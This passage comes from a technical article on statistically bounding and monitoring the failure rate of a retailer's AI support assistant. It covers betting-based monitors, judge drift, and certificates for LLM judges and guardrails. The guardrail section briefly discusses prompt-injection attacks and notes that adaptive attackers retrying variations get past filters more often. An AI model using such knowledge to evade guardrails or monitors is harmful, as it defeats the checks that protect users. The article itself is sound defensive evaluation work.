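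Even if false alarms are limited, none of these assumptions ensures that the monitor detects a real failure. For example, a monitor that tracks only questions and answers would have missed the shortened returns window, because neither changed. Solozobov tested ungraded monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The ungraded signals detected every change that affected the inputs, whether or not the link between inputs and fraud had also changed. They detected nothing when only that link changed. Ungraded monitoring can give an early warning, but the retailer still needs some grades.

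### How long an alarm takes

With grades, the evaluator can work out the delay in advance. Suppose the monitor tests whether the failure rate is at most 1% by betting that it is 5%. The multipliers are

- failure: 0.05/0.01 = 5
- success: 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96.

The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5% from the first day, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

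0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per graded case. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, and dividing one by the other gives about 73 graded cases. The true average is closer to 87, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually takes the wealth well past 20. Half of all runs finish within about 66 cases, but one in ten needs more than about 190.

If the retailer grades a random 1% of conversations, 73 graded cases represent about 7,300 conversations and 365 failures. The average of 87 graded cases represents about 8,700 conversations and 435 failures. If grades arrive a month late because they depend on outcomes, another 50,000 conversations take place in the meantime, and 2,500 of them fail.

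Smaller increases are harder to detect. At a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, the alarm may never go off, because the bet on 5% gains on average only when the rate is above about 2.5%. A bet on 2% would need about 770 graded cases to raise the alarm. By then, there would have been about 77,000 conversations and more than 1,500 failures, which is more failures than the larger increase would cause before detection.

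Grading more conversations shortens the delay proportionally. If the retailer grades 10% instead of 1%, the 365 failures fall to about 37. The evaluator can also grade billing disputes more often than order tracking and keep a separate monitor for each, as long as the monitors share the error allowance. In a simulation in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a single monitor for all topics never did, even with 30% of cases graded.

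### Restarts and change detectors

A more serious weakness is that a long period with few failures makes the monitor slow to detect a later rise. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.2% of cases while the monitor grades 10,000 of them. The bet on 5% loses steadily, and the wealth shrinks to about 1 divided by a number with 165 digits. If the failure rate then jumps to 5%, the gambler has to win all of that back before the wealth can reach 20, which takes about 9,300 more graded cases. If the monitor grades 1% of conversations, the assistant will have had 930,000 more conversations by then and failed in about 46,000 of them.

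The evaluator can fix this with a restarting monitor, which raises the gambler's wealth back to 1 before the next bet whenever it falls below 1. The delay after a jump to 5% is then about 73 cases again, however long the assistant has worked well. This is a version of the CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to get the same protection: start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any one of the tests does.

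The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the gambler is never given another unit after the first. A gambler who gets a new unit after every bad run will eventually reach 20 by luck alone, which triggers a false alarm. Statisticians therefore describe such monitors, called change detectors, by their average run length, the average time until a false alarm. With an alarm at wealth b, the average run length is at least b graded cases.

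At a threshold of 20, this guarantees an average of 20 graded cases before a false alarm. The true average is longer, because the alarm requires at least two failures, which take 200 cases on average at a 1% failure rate. To guarantee an average of 10,000 graded cases, or 20 months at 500 grades a month, the retailer has to set the threshold at 10,000. The delay in detecting a jump to a 5% failure rate is then about 223 cases (ln 10,000 divided by 0.0413).

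A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. A rule that raises the alarm on the first case half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 cases has an average run length of about 10,000 too. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that restarting monitors cannot behave like this. These monitors are e-detectors, processes whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of cases so far. For an e-process, the limit is 1 regardless of the number of cases. If an e-detector raises the alarm at b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b. The retailer's monitor, with a threshold of 10,000, therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first 500 graded cases, which take about a month to collect.

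To keep the 5% limit for all time, an evaluator can divide the first unit instead of adding new money. The gambler sets aside 1/(k × (k + 1)) of it for a new bet that starts at case k. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. The share for case 10,001 is about 1/100,000,000, and at a 5% failure rate it takes about 520 cases to grow to the required 20.

| Monitor | Graded cases | Conversations | Failures |
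|---|---|---|---|
| No restart, alarm at 20 | 9,300 | 930,000 | 46,000 |
| Divided first unit, alarm at 20 | 520 | 52,000 | 2,600 |
| Restart, alarm at 10,000 | 223 | 22,300 | 1,100 |
| Restart, alarm at 20 | 73 | 7,300 | 365 |

*Approximate delay when the failure rate jumps to 5% after 10,000 graded cases at 0.2%, with 1% of conversations graded.*

The first two monitors have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two will eventually raise one, on average after at least 10,000 and 20 graded cases respectively. Which kind is better depends on what happens after an alarm. The retailer can tolerate a false alarm every few months if the response is for someone to read fifty transcripts, but probably not if the alarm shuts down the service.

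All four monitors bet on a failure rate of exactly 5%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) develops a restarting strategy for an evaluator who doesn't know when the shift will come or how large it will be. In a simulation with a large shift present from the start, the strategy raised the alarm after a median of 12 observations, compared with 6 for the best constant bet chosen in hindsight.

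### False alarms from dependent data

These guarantees assume that when the assistant is within the limit, each graded case has at most a 1% chance of failure, whatever the results of earlier cases. An evaluator can unknowingly break this assumption by grading every message in each sampled conversation. If an early misunderstanding causes five failures in a row, they multiply the wealth by 3,125 and set off the alarm, even if the assistant fails on far fewer than 1% of messages overall. Grading one randomly chosen message per conversation avoids this problem.

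Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how badly this can go in practice. They studied forecasting systems that adjust to new data, using five public data streams that include weather, traffic and electricity use. A monitor ranked each new forecast error among earlier ones and bet that it would be unusually large. If the errors are exchangeable, the classical version of such a monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. On streams the researchers had not corrupted, the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs. That monitor differed from the classical version in a few respects, but the classical version also raised an alarm in all 180 of its runs.

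Real streams do change, so some of those alarms may have had a real cause. A controlled simulation isolated the false alarms caused by overlapping forecasts. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, and a new one began at every step, so consecutive errors shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. When each forecast had independent outcomes, the classical monitor raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, as the theory predicts. When the forecasts shared outcomes and nothing else changed, it raised an alarm in 58 or 59 of 60. Using only every 96th error restored the guarantee in the simulation. On the real streams it greatly reduced the number of alarms, but there is no proof that they would stay below 5%.

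The retailer would make the same mistake if it fed the past seven days' failure count into the monitor every day, because each bad day would then appear in seven counts.

Han and colleagues also found that responding to an alarm can do harm. In their system, an alarm made the forecaster discard part of what it had learned. When outcomes arrived immediately, forecasts went wildly wrong in 60 of 450 runs with this reset and in 1 of 450 without it. With realistic delays in the outcomes, such breakdowns were rare either way. In another test, they introduced a lasting change. A detector that monitored the original, unadjusted model detected the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but the same detector found nothing when it monitored the adjusted model, because the adjustments had compensated for the change. An evaluator of a learning assistant could therefore run the tested version on the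 same questions as a fixed comparison.

### When the judge changes

When a language model acts as the judge, the measured failure rate may rise either because the assistant got worse or because the supplier updated the judge. Li's method for telling these apart uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current judge grades one of them again. Changes in the assistant cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed.

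The method runs two betting games side by side, one on new conversations and one on the anchors. If only the game on new conversations raises an alarm, the method concludes that the system has changed. If the anchor game raises an alarm first, or within a set number of cases after the game on new conversations does, it concludes that the judge has changed. When only the system has changed, the chance that the method wrongly attributes the change to the judge is at most the anchor game's error allowance.

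Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. In the first, one version of Google's Gemini model replaced another, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The second was a stricter grading prompt, which made the assistant appear to get worse. With a waiting period of 300 cases, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test on recent data after each new grade, a common industry practice, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

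The method works only if the judge regrades anchors often enough. Otherwise, false evidence against the assistant can build up faster than evidence against the judge. The method also doesn't separate two changes that happen together. If the judge and the assistant both get worse in the same week, the verdict is "judge", and the assistant's decline may go unnoticed until someone has repaired the judge and restarted the monitor. The anchors can reveal only changes that affect answers like the ones they contain. If a new judge is more lenient about gift cards and no anchor mentions them, the anchor game will not detect the difference.

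### Harm before the alarm

Even the fastest monitor in the table lets several hundred failures through when the retailer grades 1% of conversations. This can be acceptable for wrong delivery dates, which the retailer can correct with an apology and a voucher. The monitor limits how long a high failure rate is likely to go unnoticed, and the evaluator can set that time by choosing what share of conversations to grade.

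A monitor of this kind offers little protection where a single failure is intolerable, such as when an answer leads a customer to use a dangerous product, because it needs failures as evidence. With the bet on 5%, one failure can raise the wealth from 1 to 5 at most, so a newly started monitor needs at least two graded failures. By the time it has them, about 200 failures have typically occurred in use.

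Preventing the first severe failure requires checking each answer or action before it takes effect. Such checks also miss failures. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms meant to detect when an AI agent's run is going wrong while it operates a computer. With the false-alarm limit set at 5% of successful runs, the alarms caught an average of 24% of failing runs in held-out data. With a limit of 20%, they caught 56%.

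## Wording a deployment claim and checking someone else's

By this stage the retailer's evaluator has test results, logs of customers' questions and a monitor. The manager who decides whether to launch the assistant will probably read only a sentence or two about them. Suppose the evaluator writes:

"The assistant's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence."

Three evaluators could write this same sentence after running different tests. One ran 299 template questions without a failure. A second computed ordinary bounds but kept extending the test after each failure, so its actual confidence level is below the stated 95%. A third graded a random sample of real conversations. The manager can't tell from the sentence which test was run, and only the third used data from customers.

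### A complete claim for the assistant

A complete claim has eight parts. In this example, the evaluator tests the assistant on questions that customers once sent to human staff, and a small pilot in June shows what customers ask the assistant itself.

| Part | Wording for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Version 4.2, with the system prompt, tools and sampling settings of 1 June. The software passes everything except order tracking, refunds and billing disputes to staff |
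| Population sampled | English-language questions that customers sent to support staff in April and May, chosen at random within each of the three types |
| Failure | An answer that either of two trained graders marks as harmful, or as wrong under the company policies of 1 June |
| Evaluation bound | No failures in 400 order-tracking questions, 100 refunds and 100 billing disputes. The bound allows early stopping and has an error allowance of 2.5% |
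| Transfer assumption | From July to October, refunds and billing disputes each make up at most 25% of questions, and questions of each type are no harder for the assistant than the tested ones |
| Evidence for it | Refunds and billing disputes each made up 20% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions in the June pilot, and customers raised the same subtopics as in the tests |
| Deployment bound | If the transfer assumption holds, the failure rate on English-language questions from July to October is below 1%, with 95% confidence |
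| Events that end the claim | A new model, prompt, tool or returns policy; a month in which either share passes 25%; an alarm from the monitor; the start of the sale on 1 November |

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the deployment bound as the budget of expected failures, here ln(1/0.025) or about 3.69, times the largest ratio of deployment share to number of tests. For order tracking, the ratio is at most 1/400, even if customers ask about nothing else. For each of the other types, it is 0.25/100, or 1/400 again. The bound is therefore 3.69/400, or about 0.92%. It would exceed 1% if either of the other types' shares rose above about 27%, so the 25% limit leaves a small margin. The other 2.5% of the error allowance is more than enough to cover sampling error in the pilot's shares.

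The 5% does not include the chance that customers' questions are harder than the tested ones. The assumption that they are not harder also has the weakest evidence in the table, because questions on the same subtopics can still differ in difficulty. A reader who doubts the claim should check this assumption first.

If the manager wants one sentence, it has to include the conditions: "If the mix of questions stays within the tested limits and the questions are no harder than last spring's, the failure rate before November will be below 1%, with 95% confidence." Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system's output.

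The definition of failure can change the result more than extra testing can. A study cited by Mukundan and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but the average potential harm was low. The failure rate is at least 47% if all these errors count as failures, but it could be far lower if only dangerous ones do.

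The definition of the system also matters, because a bound for a model that answers complete written cases does not cover a model that talks to patients. In another study, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow good advice.

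### A certificate for a judge

Published guarantees often include most of the eight parts, but spread them over a theorem, an appendix and a limitations section. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of a judge that classifies an assistant's answers as safe or unsafe. The judge is an existing safety model with a small fine-tuned add-on, called an adaptor. The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory and is calculated from the judge's error rate on a set of graded examples, the number of examples, and the length of the compressed adaptor in bits. Length matters because there are few short adaptors, so a short one that fits the examples well is less likely to have done so by luck. Accounting for length lets the evaluator train and certify the judge on the same examples.

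The paper's most compact design can reduce an adaptor to 80 bits. On the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, the bound for such an adaptor is about 8% by the formula, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The largest dataset, BeaverTails, has about 300,000 examples, so a compact adaptor's length adds little to the bound. Compact adaptors still had bounds between 17% and 23% on BeaverTails, mostly because the judges made mistakes. Standard adaptors, which take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on that dataset, had a bound of 100%.

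The certificate bounds only the judge's error rate. The assistant's failure rate is at most that error rate plus the share of answers the judge flags. If the judge's error rate is at most 17% and it flags nothing, the retailer can conclude only that the assistant fails at most 17% of the time. The theorem assumes a fixed sample size, so it does not allow early stopping.

Lamb and colleagues' certificate applies only if the weights of the model that writes the answers, its decoding procedure (how it chooses words), its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same between certification and deployment. If any of them changes, the evaluator has to recompute the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution. The examples may include attacks and long conversations, as long as deployment has the same distribution of them. The retailer could not use the BeaverTails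 figures, because its own assistant did not write the answers in that dataset.

### A certificate for a guardrail

A guardrail is a filter that blocks or allows messages. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a general-purpose language model and searches for a system prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks.

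Testing several versions of a system until one passes can produce false claims, just as repeated looks at the data can. Suppose a retailer writes 20 system prompts for its assistant, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and tests each on 299 questions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one prompt passes without a failure is 64%. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 prompts keeps that chance below 5%, but each prompt then needs 597 failure-free questions to pass. A claim should therefore state how many versions the evaluator tried.

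CPS, the simpler of Jawad and colleagues' two procedures, makes this correction. It generates 20 prompts, uses separate data to compute an upper bound on each one's missed-attack rate, and discards those whose bound is above the limit. From the rest, it picks the prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless messages. The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. To keep the guarantee valid, it limits the search's access to information about the attacks reserved for certification.

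The limits on missed attacks were 10%, 20% and 30%, with an error allowance of 10%. On fresh test data, every certified prompt stayed within its limit. In 12 settings involving prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, CRISP always found a prompt it could certify, while CPS found none in 4 of them.

Jawad and colleagues write that their guarantee is "distribution-free, but it is not unconditional". A change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. It also does not cover attackers who adapt. If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. In a separate experiment, attackers could try up to 100 variations of each attack. No more than 7% of attacks succeeded against the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit, compared with about 80% against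 a prompt from an ordinary optimiser. This is encouraging, but Jawad and colleagues present it as a robustness check, not as part of the guarantee.

### A certificate for a model that keeps learning

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that keep fine-tuning a model while they use it. The system releases an answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold, and an automatic verifier checks every answer, including the withheld ones. The method runs a betting game for each of 15 possible thresholds and uses the most permissive threshold it has certified.

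The main theorem bounds the share of released answers that fail the verifier's check. With a stated probability, this share stays below the target at all times, apart from an allowance for drift and an excess that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The theorem gives the size of the excess only up to unspecified constants, so the retailer could not calculate it. For scale, Hoeffding's inequality for a single planned look at 10,000 answers allows an excess of 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the retailer's whole limit.

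The theorem also depends on a result about false certification: with high probability, the method never uses an unsafe threshold. This result requires the stability condition that the most permissive safe threshold never becomes stricter between restarts of the betting games. Suppose the method certifies a threshold after 5,000 good answers, and then an update makes the model overconfident. The threshold is no longer safe, but it stays certified until the next restart.

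The abstract omits this condition. It mentions two other assumptions, that each update uses only past data and that a more permissive threshold never has a lower failure rate, but neither implies stability over time. The exact condition appears only in the theorem. One appendix describes it more loosely and allows the safe threshold to tighten by one step, which the theorem does not.

In 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the target. It also stayed within the target under 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the data, but the method released no answers under 9 of them. Khosravi and Huo limit the guarantee to what the verifier checks, so it would not cover missed diagnoses if the verifier checked only for wrong doses. They leave imperfect verifiers, such as language-model judges, to future work.

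### Signs of an overreaching claim

"Real-world" is a warning sign when a claim names no population. For example, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system stopped driving the car. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the companies chose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so a lower disengagement rate does not show that a car is safer. The paper treats the conditions of deployment as part of the claim. If a supplier tells the retailer that its model has "proven real-world reliability", the retailer should ask which users, tasks and months the evidence covers.

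A count of failures is also hard to interpret without a count of uses. Lin and colleagues point out that a system with more users has more opportunities to fail, so we cannot rank two systems by their raw numbers of crashes or complaints.

"Distribution-free" is a warning sign when the writer takes it to mean "for any deployment". P can be any distribution, but Q must still equal P.

Running a larger test, as some evaluators do when theirs is criticized as unrepresentative, doesn't help if the new test leaves out the same cases. Suppose 10% of the retailer's customers write in Spanish and the tests were all in English. Even after 10,000 more English tests, the deployment bound would still be above 10%, because the assistant might fail on every Spanish question. Adding just 34 failure-free Spanish tests to 299 failure-free English ones would bring the bound down to 0.9%. According to Lin and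 colleagues, more data improve an evaluation only when they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

### What regulators and scholars ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Mukundan and colleagues describe its provision on validity, called MEASURE 2.5, which covers showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. The accompanying playbook distinguishes three kinds of validity:

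- construct validity: the test measures what it claims to measure
- internal validity: the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied
- external validity: the conclusion extends to the people, conditions, periods and ways of working in which the system will operate.

External validity concerns whether a result obtained under P also holds under Q. The playbook recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field, and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

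The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and data, including whether the data suit the context of use. Article 10(2)(d) concerns assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that deploy a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An order-support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but its evaluator could still use these articles as a checklist.

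Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions also prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim behind a consequential decision. The institution states the claim, the evidence for it, what could undermine it, why it applies in this setting, how far people may rely on it, who answers challenges and what would require a new assessment. The model's supplier provides evidence about the model's abilities and known limitations, while the organisation that deploys the model has to justify how it uses it. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

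| Finding | Response | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "The assistant is safe" |
| The evidence is insufficient | Gather more, narrow the use or wait | "Below 1% for all customers", based on English tests |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | The complete claim for July to October |
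| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an assumption fails | Suspend the use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The retailer shortens its returns window in August |

The Validity Case also discusses claims that a bound on a failure rate cannot support. In one example, a model predicts whether a job applicant would stay for a year. An employer rejects applicants with low scores and tells them they lack diligence. Even a perfect bound on the model's forecasting errors would not support that explanation, because people also leave jobs over poor conditions or better offers.

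Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold. They want the required evidence to depend on the claim, the severity of errors and whether anyone can reverse them. The Validity Case is still a proposal, and they say studies need to establish whether assessors reach consistent findings and whether decisions improve. They add that producing more documents would not show either.

### Uses with no defensible distribution

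Mukundan and colleagues also argue that some open-ended uses of language models may have no defensible deployment distribution. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations does not show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer, the interface and the task, and an evaluator cannot work out that process from past conversations alone. They conclude that a benchmark average is not a guarantee for future use unless the evaluator can justify assumptions that connect the tests to that use. They accept that a restricted workflow may have a defensible distribution. Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, the retailer's assistant is a plausible example, because it handles three types of question and passes on the rest.

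This objection concerns predictions. Even for a general-purpose chatbot, a random sample of last month's conversations can still bound the share that failed.

It can also be worth reporting conditional bounds on future use. After 1,000 failure-free tests, we can state with 95% confidence that "if no kind of conversation becomes more than three times as common as in the tests, the failure rate is below 0.9%", even if no one can show that the condition will be met. Readers can then debate the condition and use a sensitivity analysis to see how much the bound depends on it. Mukundan and colleagues suggest a similar approach when evidence leaves a range of possibilities, which is to ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range.

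Conditional bounds can also show that a system is not ready. If an assistant fails on at least 5% of test cases, and every kind of case is at least half as common in deployment as in the tests, the assistant will fail on at least 2.5% of deployment cases. The retailer could reject it on that basis without knowing more about its customers.

The main risk of reporting a conditional bound is that people will repeat the number without the condition. For a general-purpose chatbot, it may also be impossible to judge whether the condition holds, since users constantly bring tasks that no test contained. A conditional bound is worth reporting if someone can describe what would make the condition false and would notice if that happened. Otherwise, the evaluator should report results for named scenarios, such as "no harmful answers in 300 simulated conversations with customers who cannot pay a bill",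 and give no overall percentage for deployment.
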